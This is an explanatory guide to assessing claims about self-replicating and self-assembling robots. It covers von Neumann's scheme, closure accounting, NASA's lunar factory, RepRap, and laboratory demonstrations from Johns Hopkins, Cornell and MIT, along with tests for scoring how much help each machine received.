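# Robots that build themselves from salvaged parts and carry their own tools: how to assess, contain and supervise them

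## What it means for a robot to build a robot

A self-replicating machine builds a working copy of itself from parts or materials in its surroundings. According to *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the subject, writers discussed the idea from the late 1600s, at first to make René Descartes' view of animals as machines look absurd. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann developed a firm theory of self-replication in the late 1940s, and the first simple physical examples followed in the 1950s.

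A more capable machine than these would find usable parts in scrap or in other robots, assemble them into working robots, including copies of itself, and make or carry the tools it needs. No known machine does all of this. Laboratories have demonstrated some of these abilities, mostly with ready-made units and a person at the controls, and *Self-Reproducing Machines* describes hardware that both copies itself and manufactures goods as mostly at the concept and prototype stage. Such assessments can become outdated quickly. This happened with xenobots, which are clumps of frog cells less than a millimetre across whose shapes came from a computer search. Gershenson and Čejková (2021) wrote in *Artificial life* that xenobots could not replicate, but in November of that year Brown (2021) reported in *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* that they did. Because xenobots are living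 tissue, their replication is weak evidence about what machines of metal, magnets and motors can do.

### Four abilities that claims run together

In self-assembly, parts or whole robots join into a larger working structure without an outside machine to put them in place. One example is FloatForm, a set of miniature robot boats that link up on the water. *Bio-Inspired Miniature Robot Boats Use Hybrid Control to Form Reconfigurable Aquatic Swarms* (Nandi, 2026) describes controlled experiments in which the boats were controlled partly on board and partly by a light central planner. The number of boats stays the same when they change their arrangement.

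Self-repair restores a damaged machine to working order. For example, a team at Columbia University built robots from Truss Links, bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and connect by magnets. (A module is a ready-made standard unit, often with its own motor, battery and processor.) In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), the preprint of a paper that Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues published in 2025 as *Robot metabolism*, a tetrahedral robot sheds a dead link and replaces it with another that it has come across. The "legged metamachines" in Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* adapt their movements and keep going when they lose a limb, but this is not self-repair because nothing replaces the limb.

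Self-replication, which some authors call self-reproduction, means that a machine builds a working copy of itself. In *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also from Columbia, an operator steered a robot of three or five modules until it had docked with the same number of spare modules. The spares then folded into a second robot of the same shape and broke away. Each spare module already contained a battery, two motors and a small computer.

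Those components came from elsewhere because the Columbia robots do no fabrication, which is making parts from raw or recycled material. Turning plastic into a wheel with a 3D printer is fabrication, whereas clipping the finished wheel to an axle is assembly. The Russian-language news report *ИИ спроектировал роботов для реальной полосы препятствий* (2026) describes the RoboBuilder experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which AI agents chose components from a ready-made set, designed extra pieces for 3D printing and wrote the programs for the motors. Researchers then put 135 of the robots together by hand, which took about 240 hours, so the AI agents designed the robots but did not build them.

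### Von Neumann's scheme

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sheet of paper needs a separate scanner and copier to be copied, and a computer file needs an operating system with a copy command, so neither copies itself. Von Neumann wanted a machine that contained its own copying equipment. He outlined one in a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and his colleague Arthur Burks later completed and published the detailed version.

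If a machine works from a complete plan of itself, the result is an infinite regress. The plan is part of the machine, so it must include a plan of the plan, which must include a plan of that, and so on. If describing the machinery takes *m* symbols, and the description must also spell itself out symbol by symbol, then its length *L* must equal *m* + *L*, which is impossible for any finite length.

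Von Neumann's way out needs a stored description, which he pictured as a tape, and three pieces of machinery. In the notation of Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, *d*<sub>X</sub> stands for the description of some machine X, and the arrow means "produces":

- The constructor, A, reads a description as instructions and builds the machine it describes: (A, *d*<sub>X</sub>) → X.
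- The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it: (B, *d*<sub>X</sub>) → *d*<sub>X</sub>.
- The controller switches A and B on in the right order and puts the new description into the new machine.

The constructor, copier and controller together form a machine, D. Given the description of any machine X, D builds X and supplies it with a copy of that description: (D, *d*<sub>X</sub>) → (X, *d*<sub>X</sub>). When D is given its own description, the controller starts the constructor, which follows *d*<sub>D</sub> and builds a second D with no tape in it. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates *d*<sub>D</sub> mark by mark. Finally, the controller inserts the duplicate in the new machine and switches the machine on. The result is (D, *d*<sub>D</sub>) → (D, *d*<sub>D</sub>). The original D is still in place, and the new one has everything it needs to repeat the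 process. In von Neumann's original version, the parent held two identical tapes, one to build from and one to copy, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) notes that the second is not logically necessary.

The design avoids the regress because the tape describes only the constructor, the copier and the controller. The tape does not need to describe itself, since the copier can duplicate it without interpreting the marks on it. *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the same history, identifies the fundamental point of the design as the machine's use of the tape twice, once as instructions and once as plain data.

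Reproduction requires both a constructor and a copier. A constructor given a tape describing itself will build another constructor, but it does not copy the tape, so the new constructor cannot build another unless somebody supplies one. A copier alone can produce tapes but not machines.

The scheme also explains heredity. Suppose the copier makes an error, so that a tape specifies an arm of 33 centimetres instead of 30. The machine that receives this tape has a normal arm, because its parent built it from the correct text. Its offspring and every later generation will have the longer arm, because the copier duplicates the error. Damage to the body isn't passed on this way. If a parent loses a sensor, its offspring still gets one, since the constructor works only from the tape. Doubrovinski uses this difference as a test for telling an object's code from its machinery, by changing something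 and checking whether the offspring inherit the change. His test is set in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. The difference is less clear in hardware, where a bent gripper may well misplace parts in the next machine. But an error in a stored plan persists by design, so it is a matter for containment as well as quality control.

Von Neumann's proof is one of logic, and it leaves out much that an engineer must provide. *From Idea to Reality* lists among the omissions fuel, energy and any means of self-maintenance, without which the machine would be very vulnerable to outside damage. Even on a grid, one machine with its tape would fill roughly 200,000 cells, and some forty years passed before anyone ran a simplified version on a computer.

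The scheme's constructor is universal, meaning it can build any machine that a tape can describe. Christopher Langton later designed far simpler patterns that copy themselves without this ability, and *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) cites his work as proof that self-reproduction does not depend on universal construction. An assessor therefore cannot dismiss a claim of self-replication just because the machine can build nothing but copies of itself.

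### Copying oneself and being copied

Growth in numbers is poor evidence that a machine copies itself. Doubrovinski gives the example of a grid in which any cell next to a "1" becomes a "1". The 1s spread without limit, but nobody would call a single cell a self-reproducing machine, because the rules of the grid produce the copies. One of his conditions for true self-reproduction is that the copying of an object's code must stop if the object's machinery is removed.

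The same sort of test is useful in a laboratory, where we can ask whose absence would end the process. With the Columbia budding robots, the process would end if the operator left, because the operator chose the route to each module and judged by eye whether it had docked. The operator therefore did much of what von Neumann assigned to the controller.

Authors differ on how much a machine must do for itself to count as self-reproducing. *Self-Reproducing Machines* reserves the term for a machine that makes its copy "after collecting and processing the required raw materials". Freitas and Merkle require only an architecturally identical copy, built with resources from outside. The budding robots fail the stricter definition because they process no raw material. They arguably meet the looser one, depending on how much of the work the operator did. Theorists have not settled the matter either.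 *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes its own formal condition as a minimal requirement that still needs sharpening. It is safer to report what a machine did, and with what help, than to argue over whether the term applies.

### Copies, goods and variation

*Self-Reproducing Machines* calls any machine that can copy itself a standard-replicator. Freitas and Merkle call a machine that can only copy itself a nonproductive replicator, and give viruses as the natural counterpart. By contrast, almost all present factory equipment makes goods but cannot copy itself.

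A maker-replicator both copies itself and makes other things. It is economically attractive because the owner pays for one machine, sends it somewhere remote, and lets it multiply before it starts on the work. Freitas and Merkle expect that copying would usually be only a tiny part of what such a machine can do. If they are right, an assessor who looks only at the copying will miss most of the machine's abilities. A replicator that can also make tools, or robots of another design, raises questions that a machine that only copies itself does not.

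The third kind, the evo-replicator, produces copies that can vary and evolve. For evolution to occur, errors must be inherited, altered machines must still be able to reproduce, and some alterations must lead to more offspring than others. Von Neumann wanted inheritable mutations, so he set aside crystal growth as a trivial case of reproduction. He hoped that his machines would grow more complex over the generations until they could solve hard problems. Designers of maker-replicators, however, generally want a machine that never acquires an ability they did not give it. The kinds overlap; von Neumann's design, for example, was an evolvable maker-replicator.

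News stories often describe robots as "evolved" when no robot has built another. For example, an evolutionary program produced the bodies of the legged metamachines in simulation, and the team at Northwestern University then assembled the best designs.

### Questions to put to a claim

Freitas and Merkle classify possible replicator designs by 137 properties, from the source of a replicator's instructions to its capacity to evolve. That is far too many for a first assessment, and because the properties describe designs, they don't cover the quality of the evidence. Seven questions are enough for a first assessment. Their order matters because an early answer often limits the possible answers to later questions.

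1. What does the machine make? The product may be a bigger robot, a repaired one, a part, a tool or a copy. Count the working robots before and after. If the claim is replication, ask whether the copy has gone on to make a copy.

2. From what does it make it? When modules arrive with motors, battery and processor inside, other factories have done most of the work. Von Neumann saw the danger. Choose parts that are too large, he warned in a passage that *From Idea to Reality* quotes, and "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". The figure to look for is closure, the share of what a copy needs that the machine can supply itself. The surroundings count as well, because a machine that copes on a bench with parts at known positions may be helpless in a scrapyard.

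3. Who makes the decisions? Publicity is a bad guide here. Columbia Engineering introduced the Truss Link work with a remark about "true autonomy" and robots that grow and repair themselves, while the preprint states that an operator controlled the links in every physical experiment. TeCoBot, a flexible robot from Colorado State University whose claws can grip another of its kind to form a larger body, is a mixed case: The Brighter Side of News' *Flexible TeCoBot robots link up to climb, carry objects and change shape* reports tests of autonomous docking, but people directed most of the changes of shape. Ask separately about the design, the search for parts, the joining and the check that a joint has held.

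4. Which tools does the work require, and where do they come from? The machine may carry them, find them or make them, or they may belong to the laboratory, as a printer or an overhead camera usually does. A tool that the parent needs for building is also something the offspring must have. If the parent cannot provide a second one, the line stops at the first generation.

5. What is the evidence? A simulation, an edited film, one success on hardware and a series of trials with the failures counted are worth very different amounts. The budding robots succeeded once with each body shape, and nobody has yet tested whether the offspring can repeat the process.

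6. How fast does it work? The useful figure is the time for a whole cycle, from the moment a machine is ready to build until its copy is ready too. That includes the search for parts and the recharging of batteries, which a film of the final docking leaves out. From the cycle time, and the share of attempts that fail, an assessor can begin to estimate the doubling time, the period in which the number of machines doubles.

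7. What stops it? Von Neumann's scheme contains no stopping rule, and on an unlimited grid the machines multiply for ever. Real ones run out of modules or charge, or the operator closes the control program. Find out which of these limits applies, whether anyone put it there on purpose, and whether it would still hold if the machine became better at finding parts.

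## Counting what the machine makes and what it must be given

A machine's closure is the fraction of a copy of itself that it can supply. This fraction depends on what the assessor counts, so the same robot may make 90% of a copy by weight but 10% by value. Before quoting any percentage, an assessor needs a closure account, which lists everything a copy requires and the source of each item.

The account starts by drawing a boundary between the machine and its surroundings. In 1967 Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, described the *Rahmen* (frame) of a self-reproducing system, which is all the outside facilities it depends on. According to *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of the history cited above, Zuse thought that a machine's autonomy depends on how complex a frame it needs. A laboratory's printer, charger and tray of spare parts all belong to the frame of a robot that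 uses them. The assessor can list them as imports or include them in the machine, but if they are included, the copy needs its own printer, charger and tray. The inconsistency to watch for is counting a printer as part of the machine when it makes parts, but as part of the room when the copy needs one.

### Parts, material, energy and information

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. In its report, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the team asked whether a system can handle matter in every way its construction requires, generate enough energy in the right form, and control the whole process. *The Next Evolution*, a later work, treats making a component and finding its raw material as separate problems. An account therefore has four headings: raw materials, component manufacture, energy and control.

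- *Parts.* Imagine the machine in pieces, down to the last screw. Parts closure is complete only if the machine can make every piece in the pile.
- *Material.* The machine must collect its raw material from its surroundings. A printer that makes its own brackets from bought plastic filament scores under parts and fails here.
- *Energy.* A robot that charges from a wall socket imports all of its energy.
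- *Information.* This covers the plans, the software and the decisions along the way. The NASA team noted that people on Earth could run the lunar factory by remote control. It would then copy its hardware but import much of the information.

Under each heading, the team distinguished between making every kind of item (qualitative closure), making enough of each (quantitative closure) and making them fast enough (throughput closure). A workshop that makes one good motor a month has qualitative closure for motors, but it fails on throughput if a copy needs eight motors and the schedule allows only a month.

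Not everyone gives the information heading the same weight. Freitas and Merkle call a manufacturing economy self-replicating if it produces all of its own structure, whether people or computers control it. By that definition, a teleoperated machine, which a person controls from a distance, can qualify. It is safer to report the four headings separately than to average them, because an average can hide the difference between a machine that scores 100% for parts and 0% for information and one that scores 50% for both.

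An assessor also has to decide what counts as a part and what counts as a raw material. In *RepRap*, a paper on a printer that makes many of its own parts, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) asked whether the raw material for a circuit board is the etched board, a plain copper-clad board, or only copper, glass and epoxy resin. They settled such cases by asking what a reasonable person would say. An assessor who has to compare two machines should write the rule down, because under a broad enough definition of "raw material", any machine makes 100% of its own parts.

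### A worked account

A hypothetical 20-kilogram robot melts scrap plastic to print its own frame and fasteners. It receives everything else ready-made. The prices are what each item would cost to buy.

| Item | Number | Mass (kg) | Price ($) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame pieces | 20 | 17.5 | 70 | printed |
| Fasteners | 60 | 0.5 | 10 | printed |
| Motors | 8 | 1.0 | 240 | imported |
| Battery | 1 | 0.8 | 80 | imported |
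| Sensors | 10 | 0.1 | 150 | imported |
| Processor board | 1 | 0.1 | 250 | imported |
| Total | 100 | 20.0 | 800 | |

The robot makes 18 kilograms out of 20, or 90% by mass. It makes 80% of the parts by number, or 50% excluding fasteners. It makes only 10% by price. Without imports, it could build only a plastic frame that cannot move, sense or compute.

The count also depends on how finely the assessor divides the robot into parts. If each motor contains 25 pieces and the assessor counts them separately, the total for the same robot rises from 100 parts to 292, and closure by number falls from 80% to 27%.

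Space engineers tend to count by mass, since every kilogram from Earth must be launched. The NASA report uses the Tukey ratio, which is the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of all inputs. For the invented robot it is 10%. The ratio is a fair guide to launch costs, but it is a poor measure of how much a system depends on outside supplies. A table published by the National Space Society lists 143,000 tons of inputs from the Moon and 4,900 tons from Earth for a planned space factory, so imports are about 3% of the total. They include 21 tons of dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. Dopants are only about one part in 7,000 of all inputs, but without them the factory could not turn its 27,000 tons of lunar silicon into working electronics.

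The table also leaves out the printer. Suppose it weighs 5 kilograms and can print 1 kilogram of its own parts, but not its rails, bearings, motors, heater and controller. A copy with its own printer then weighs 25 kilograms, of which the robot makes 19, and closure by mass falls from 90% to 76%. At 50 grams an hour, printing those 19 kilograms takes 380 hours, or nearly 16 days. If the printer draws 100 watts, it uses 38 kilowatt-hours, about 240 full charges of a 160 watt-hour battery. The robot therefore needs a wall socket or a solar panel, which would have to be imported too.

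### Why closure recedes

Adding the printer lowered the score because the printer is itself made of parts. The same thing happens with motors. To make them, the robot needs a coil winder and wire. The winder has a motor, bearings and a controller, and drawing wire takes hard dies, which need a grinder. The NASA team described closure engineering as a cycle in which each new machine fills one gap and may open others. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets the strict requirement that the factory make every component of itself and every tool it uses to make those components.

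Suppose the robot lacks *n* kinds of part, and the equipment for making each one requires, on average, *r* further kinds that the robot also lacks. Each of those requires *r* more, so the robot must learn to make *n*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) kinds in total. If *r* is less than 1, this sum equals *n*/(1 − *r*). A robot that lacks 20 kinds of part must then learn to make 40 if *r* is 0.5, and 200 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the list of parts to make never ends, and complete closure is impossible.

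In practice *r* tends to fall as a workshop grows, because a lathe added to make one shaft can turn many others. In a 1980 argument retold in the NASA report, Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro reasoned that machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, that these can be made with fewer operations than there are parts, and that the operations can be carried out by fewer machines still. Freitas and Merkle point to the factories of the United States, which together can plainly produce more factories. Both arguments show that closure is possible for something as large as an industrial economy, but neither gives the smallest size that would work, which the NASA team called unknown.

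The choice of process matters too. Freitas and Merkle describe a later lunar factory, designed by Gregory Chirikjian, that relies on casting because castings can be used to make new moulds. Laser sintering, which fuses powder into solid shapes, would have required the factory to make lasers. The NASA team had kept a laser for finishing parts. In *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the report, the team suggested that a laser could cut its own mirrors, but conceded that they had no satisfactory answer on parts and assembly closure for the whole laser.

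Von Neumann expected to find a minimum number of parts, called the von Neumann threshold, below which "complication is degenerative" and a machine can only build something simpler than itself. Above it, a machine can build its equal or better. *The Next Evolution* cites Kabamba and colleagues (2011) for progress in the theory, but describes production closure, the chapter's term for closure of parts, as still unsolved for physical machines in general. The threshold also depends on the frame, since a machine with more outside help can be simpler.

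### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA factory was designed but never built. A "seed" of 100 metric tons would land, spend a year unfolding into a disc 120 metres across, and then produce 100 tons of its own components a year. Mining robots would feed lunar soil to a chemical plant, and other machines would cast and finish the parts, mostly in aluminium. Assembly robots would then put the parts together under a roof of solar cells.

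The team chose the 100 tons and the one year, though people sometimes cite them as results. A hundred tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and earlier studies had used similar figures. The team's own subsystem estimates, which it called crude, added up to between 63 and 146 tons, with a power demand of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The one engineering reason for not choosing a much lower mass was that many of the subsystems were close to the size at which they stop shrinking in proportion. For instance, the smallest practical acid-leach plant for processing soil weighed about a ton.

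The parts to be sent from Earth are another source of confusion. The well-known 90–96% closure figure comes from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves. The remaining 4–10% were "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, and that must be supplied from outside, as humans must get vitamin C from food. Freitas and Merkle explain that the NASA team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, with a chip plant on site and no vitamin parts. Only information might still come from Earth. The team nevertheless concluded that partial closure could be the more practical near-term goal, and that importing 5–10% might well be cheaper.

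The case for material closure rests on the team's calculation of how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. A factory limited to 18 chemical elements would need 45 kilograms, and one using the 84 elements in the team's estimate based on American industry would need 2,984. In every case, the first 90% of closure took only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, and the last few per cent multiplied the digging by ten to a thousand.

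The team made no such calculation for parts, because a full parts list would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work. Instead, it argued from plausibility. It guessed that there would be a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds, averaging 100 grams each, and reasoned that casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could produce the common ones, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes. The casting robot would have had to mould a part every 30 seconds, all year round. The argument did not cover electronics, and even the weight of the chip plant was uncertain, given as 7 tons in the appendix and 3 in the main report.

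The appendix also gave an estimate of 10 to 20 years for developing the necessary automation, given enough money. More than forty years later, the factory is still a proposal. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024), a conference abstract, returns to the idea with a 10-ton seed that would grow to 100 tons before copying itself.

### RepRap

RepRap, by contrast, was a working desktop printer that built objects from melted plastic. Its inventor, Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath, had a modest goal and meant it to reproduce only with human help. Jones and colleagues compare it to clover, which relies on bees for pollination and gives them nectar in return. The printer would make a kit of parts, a person would assemble them into a second printer, and in return the person would get whatever useful things the printers made in between. Any part that the machine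 could not print had to be cheap and easy to buy anywhere in the world, so the team ruled out processes that need a laser, as well as milling, because the cutting forces require a massive cast base.

In the test described in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) used the printer to make a set of its own parts and assembled a working copy with them. The copy then printed one of its own parts, which showed that it could print well enough to do so, but not that it could make a full set for a third printer. Excluding fasteners, 48% of the copy's parts by number were self-made. Sells thought a revised design could reach 67%, and that new tool heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer might raise this to 94%. He did not expect the printer to make motors, solenoids, conductive cable, a heating element or some of the electronic components until the far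 future, so even a printer with 94% self-made parts would need bought motors to run.

The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70% on its website, and planned for future versions to make their own circuitry, though not their chips. Readers need to know which version of the printer each figure describes, and whether it counts fasteners, before treating the change from 48% to 70% as a measure of progress.

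Jones and colleagues estimated that about 4,500 RepRap machines existed after two and a half years. That is a lot for a machine with such low closure, but it is little evidence of copying. *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (Hackaday, 2016), whose writer had been part of a group that built one of the first RepRaps in the United States, observes that hardly any owners print printers for others and that a mass-produced printer costs much less.

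### Chips, bearings, magnets and batteries

The same few imports turn up in account after account, for different reasons.

Chips are difficult because the plant that makes them is far larger than its product. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1 by weight, or several tons of equipment for several ounces of chips. In printed electronics, a printer lays down conductive tracks that replace the wiring of a circuit board, but the processor still comes from a chip factory.

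The balls and rings in a ball bearing are hard steel, ground to within thousandths of a millimetre. Making them takes a furnace and a precision grinder, which itself needs bearings. Plain sleeve bearings of plastic or bronze are much easier to make, but they waste more power in friction and usually wear faster, so the designer has to allow for bigger motors and more spares.

The strongest common magnets are about 27% neodymium by weight. The NASA team put the neodymium content of lunar soil at 38 parts per million and assumed that a plant would recover 93% of it. On those figures, one kilogram of magnets would require about 7.5 tons of soil, whereas the whole 18-element factory needed only 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Ore on Earth is far richer, but someone must still separate the metal, mill the alloy to a powder away from air, press it in a magnetic field and bake it. An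 induction motor avoids this work because it uses no permanent magnets, but it weighs more for the same power.

The hard part of making lithium batteries is chemical purity. Each cell consists of thin, even coatings and a porous film, sealed in a space with almost no moisture. A workshop could make lead-acid batteries much more easily, but they store perhaps a fifth as much energy per kilogram, so the motors would have to move more weight.

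A motor combines several of these difficulties, since it needs insulated wire, bearings and usually magnets. When a developer announces a printed motor, an assessor can ask which of these parts were printed, and how the motor's power and working life compare with those of a bought one. *More Recent Developments*, written around 2020, reported that nobody could yet print a complete robot, including its electronics, actuators and power source, without assistance, but that work was moving quickly towards this. The Columbia budding robots and the RoboBuilder robots, both from 2026, still relied on ready-made components.

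Automated machine shops have a longer history than their publicity implies. The NASA appendix mentions a Japanese plant, due to open in late 1980, where Fujitsu Fanuc's robots would make other robots with about 100 people supervising. The team called this a giant first step, but its test was whether such a plant could make all of its own machines and components. A shop that machines and assembles robots but buys the chips does not pass. Freitas and Merkle give Ford's River Rouge complex as an early case of nearly complete closure, because it turned iron ore, coal and rubber into finished vehicles. That closure applied only to making cars, which took 1,100 acres, and nobody claimed that the complex could make a copy of itself.

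### The case for and against full closure at small scale

No known law of physics or logic forbids a small machine from making all of itself, and bacteria come close to doing so. Freitas and Merkle think that the economics would improve at the scale of molecules. They cite a design for a molecular arm with only about 50 parts. To copy itself, the arm would have to build about 50 times the mass of a typical part, compared with 35,000 times for the chip plant, but this comparison depends on assembly methods that nobody has shown to work. For machines the size of a robot or a workshop, the stronger argument for self-sufficiency is distance. If every kilogram has to come from Earth, a larger and more self-sufficient plant may pay for itself, and it can become self-sufficient in stages. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tons on the Moon over about 20 years,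 starting with remotely operated equipment that cannot fully copy itself and working towards full closure. That figure comes from what the paper calls simple modelling.

The objections to this are that some equipment cannot shrink and that the last few per cent is very hard to achieve. Jones and colleagues add an argument from biology. Almost every living thing depends on other species, and microbes that can live on minerals alone are extremely rare. They see no reason for a machine on Earth to follow such a rare strategy.

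Their argument is convincing for machines on Earth, where a motor can be ordered or may be found in a scrapheap. A builder who wants many robots has little to gain from teaching them to make chips. The parts that must still be imported will limit how far the machines can multiply, and an outsider could withhold those parts. For estimating that limit or deciding what to withhold, a list of critical imports, with the number of suppliers and the likelihood of finding each item secondhand, is far more useful to the assessor than the percentage.

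## Judging a demonstration of self-assembly or self-replication

A closure account covers what goes into a copy. To judge a demonstration, an assessor also has to find out how much of the work the machine did and how reliably it did it. The result is rarely a plain yes or no. Hod Lipson, whose laboratories at Cornell and later Columbia built two of the machines described below, told The Engineer that self-replication is "not just a binary property" but a continuum. Each of the six tests in this table is therefore scored from 0 to 2.

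| Test | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts supplied | Units with their own motor and processor, or living cells | Subsystems that work only when joined | Passive pieces or raw material |
| Surroundings | Parts at fixed points | Parts scattered over a prepared area | Ground that nobody prepared |
| Decisions | A person steers | A fixed program or an outside computer | The units respond to parts wherever they turn up |
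| Energy | An outside source throughout | A charge that comes inside the parts | The machine gathers its own |
| Fertility | No copy has made a copy | One further generation | Several further generations |
| Trials | No success on hardware, or one | Repeated runs, failures described loosely | A series with every failure counted |

The first four tests measure how much help a machine gets, and a developer can reduce one kind of help by increasing another. For example, a painted line on the floor can replace a camera, and a more sophisticated module can make up for a less careful operator. If a new machine improves on one of these tests, assessors should check that it has not got worse on the other three.

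The fertility test comes from NASA's 1980 lunar study, which recommended it for demonstrations of replication. It reveals faults that would not show in a film of the new robot driving about. For example, a copy with a weak gripper may move well but be unable to build anything.

The last test in the table matters more than its position suggests. A machine that works only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt, so a single success rules out very little. Twenty successes in a row are much better evidence, because a machine with a success rate below about 86% would achieve that less than 5% of the time. This holds only if the developer reports every attempt.

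### Parts in known places

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University ran one of the first experimental programmes on self-replicating robots of everyday size. The group defined self-replication as "the process of assembling a functional robot from passive components" (quoted by Freitas and Merkle), where the new robot is an exact copy of its builder. The definition does not specify who steers the builder or who makes the components.

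The group dealt with steering in stages. In 2002 eight student teams built LEGO robots that a person drove by remote control, so the students could concentrate on the mechanics. The rules encouraged them to use many simple subsystems instead of a few complicated ones. According to Freitas and Merkle, one design relied on a ramp and a tunnel with a wedge in its ceiling that forced a connector into place. Another robot squeezed its copy together by pushing the parts against the arena wall. These fixtures did some of the assembly, so an assessor should count them as tools the robots could not make.

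In *A semi-autonomous replicating robotic system*, Suthakorn, Kwon and Chirikjian (2003) described a second stage, in which a robot replicated under human supervision. In the same month, in *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system*, Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian (2003) reported what they believed was the first fully autonomous self-replicating robot.

This robot worked on a two-by-three-metre surface marked with blue lines and silver spots. A copy needed four parts: a controller, a left tread, a right tread and a gripper unit with sensors. The controller sat at the assembly spot, and the other three parts lay at known places along the lines. The robot followed a line until a light sensor detected the first part, closed its gripper on it, turned until it found the next line, and followed that to the silver spot. There it opened the gripper and gave the part a final push, while magnets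 and shaped blocks aligned the two pieces. It did the same with the other two parts. Twenty seconds after completion, the new robot switched itself on, drove to the starting point and began the same routine. One cycle took 135 seconds.

The result does well on several tests. Freitas and Merkle quote Suthakorn's statement that all the copies could complete the process themselves, so it passes the fertility test. He also reported more than 20 trials, with slight grasping errors in "a few" because somebody had placed a part badly. Freitas and Merkle list no power source, but the new robot starts without help, so one of the four parts presumably included a battery.

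The demonstration's weak point is that the surroundings were prepared for the robot. Somebody had to set out the parts, and the robot did not search for anything. It is fair to call the driving "autonomous", as long as the reader understands that the painted lines supplied most of the route.

Chirikjian's group later built a robot that put together six simpler subsystems in a partly structured space. The group measured how simple the subsystems were by counting the active elements in each. Counting them is useful for any assessor, because a total of six or four parts means little until one knows what each part contains. More parts also mean more joints, any of which can fail.

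At Cornell, Victor Zykov, Efstathios Mytilinaios, Bryant Adams and Lipson took the opposite approach and made every part a small robot. Their 2005 *Nature* paper, *Self-Reproducing Machines*, is separate from the history chapter of the same title cited earlier. Weiss, writing for Science News, described the robots as fist-sized cubes, which the team called molecubes. Each has two plastic halves that swivel against each other along a diagonal plane, and contains a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets. Swivelling one half points its faces in new directions, so a straight stack of cubes can bend over, and the magnets let the stack pick up or release a cube.

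Innovations Report's *Simple but seminal* describes how a stack of four cubes copies itself. The stack bends down and sets its top cube on the table as the base of the copy. It then collects new cubes from feeding stations and adds them one by one. A stack cannot reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished copy helps by moving itself into position. The process took about two and a half minutes. According to the original figure caption, which the blog post *Robotics* (2005) reproduces, people intervened only to refill the two feeding stations.

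The cubes drew power through contacts on the table's surface, and *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005) notes that they could not replicate unless the experimenters fed them modules. Each cube already stored the complete replication program, so there was nothing for von Neumann's copier to copy. The parent contributed the arrangement of the cubes, which for a straight stack of four is very little information.

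More elaborate bodies were possible in principle, but Lipson told Live Science (*New Robots Clone Themselves*) that adding cubes raised practical difficulties. Keeping the modules from toppling as they moved had already been a challenge. *Evolved and Designed Self-Reproducing Modular Robotics* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues, 2007) extended the work to a range of body shapes, some designed by people and others by an evolutionary program. It reported two physical versions that each reached two generations of reproduction. The cubes thus passed the fertility test, though they still needed a powered table and modules from the same supply.

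### Parts that arrive at random

A living cell copies its DNA from molecules that drift past in no particular order. *Machines making other machines* (2005) describes a similar machine built by Saul Griffith and colleagues at MIT. A low-friction air table shakes many small robotic tiles around at random. Each tile has hooks that it can open and close, sensors that identify its neighbours, and a program that controls when it links.

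The machine to copy is a string of tiles in a particular order. Freitas and Merkle explain that Griffith used two kinds of tile to represent data, much as a computer uses 0 and 1. Suppose the string reads A-B-B-A. When a free tile bumps into the first position, it latches on, and the hooks then release it unless it is an A. Once the right tile sits beside each position and the new tiles have joined to one another, there are two strings with the same order. Soft Machines' *Self-replicating (macro-)bots* describes the process as two steps, recognition and error correction.

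The second step makes the scheme practical. If one tile in ten settled in the wrong place, only 59% of five-tile copies would be correct. Reducing the error rate to one in a hundred raises that to 95%. The difference is greater for longer strings.

Griffith's tiles do better than the Johns Hopkins and Cornell robots on surroundings and decisions, because nobody lays out the parts and each tile reacts to whatever it meets. They do badly on energy, because the table does all the moving. Bray and Groß (2023), in *Recent Developments in Self-Assembling Multi-Robot Systems*, point out that an outside force of this kind can usually act only within a bounded arena. A simple control for any system that relies on shaking is to run it with no starting string. If strings form anyway, the tiles are assembling themselves rather than being copied from a "parent" string.

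The same tests apply to self-assembly, except for fertility, since self-assembly doesn't require reproduction. Published figures need careful comparison. In their review, Bray and Groß list connection times from under a tenth of a second for SMORES-EP, a magnetic module, to 195 seconds for FireAnt3D, whose modules fuse by melting a polymer. Those times leave out aligning the connectors, which may be the hard part. Strength also matters, and FireAnt3D's joint withstands nearly three times the pull of SMORES-EP's. Bray and Groß also found that researchers had tested only a small portion of the control algorithms on real robots.

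A large number of modules can distract from what the modules do. *These smart bricks know what object they make up* (Hutson, September 2026) describes blocks that work out the shape of the object they belong to by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Real assemblies of up to 197 blocks identified their shape every time. This is an impressive result in distributed sensing and could one day help a robot check its own construction. But the blocks do not move or join together on their own, so the experiment is not evidence of self-assembly.

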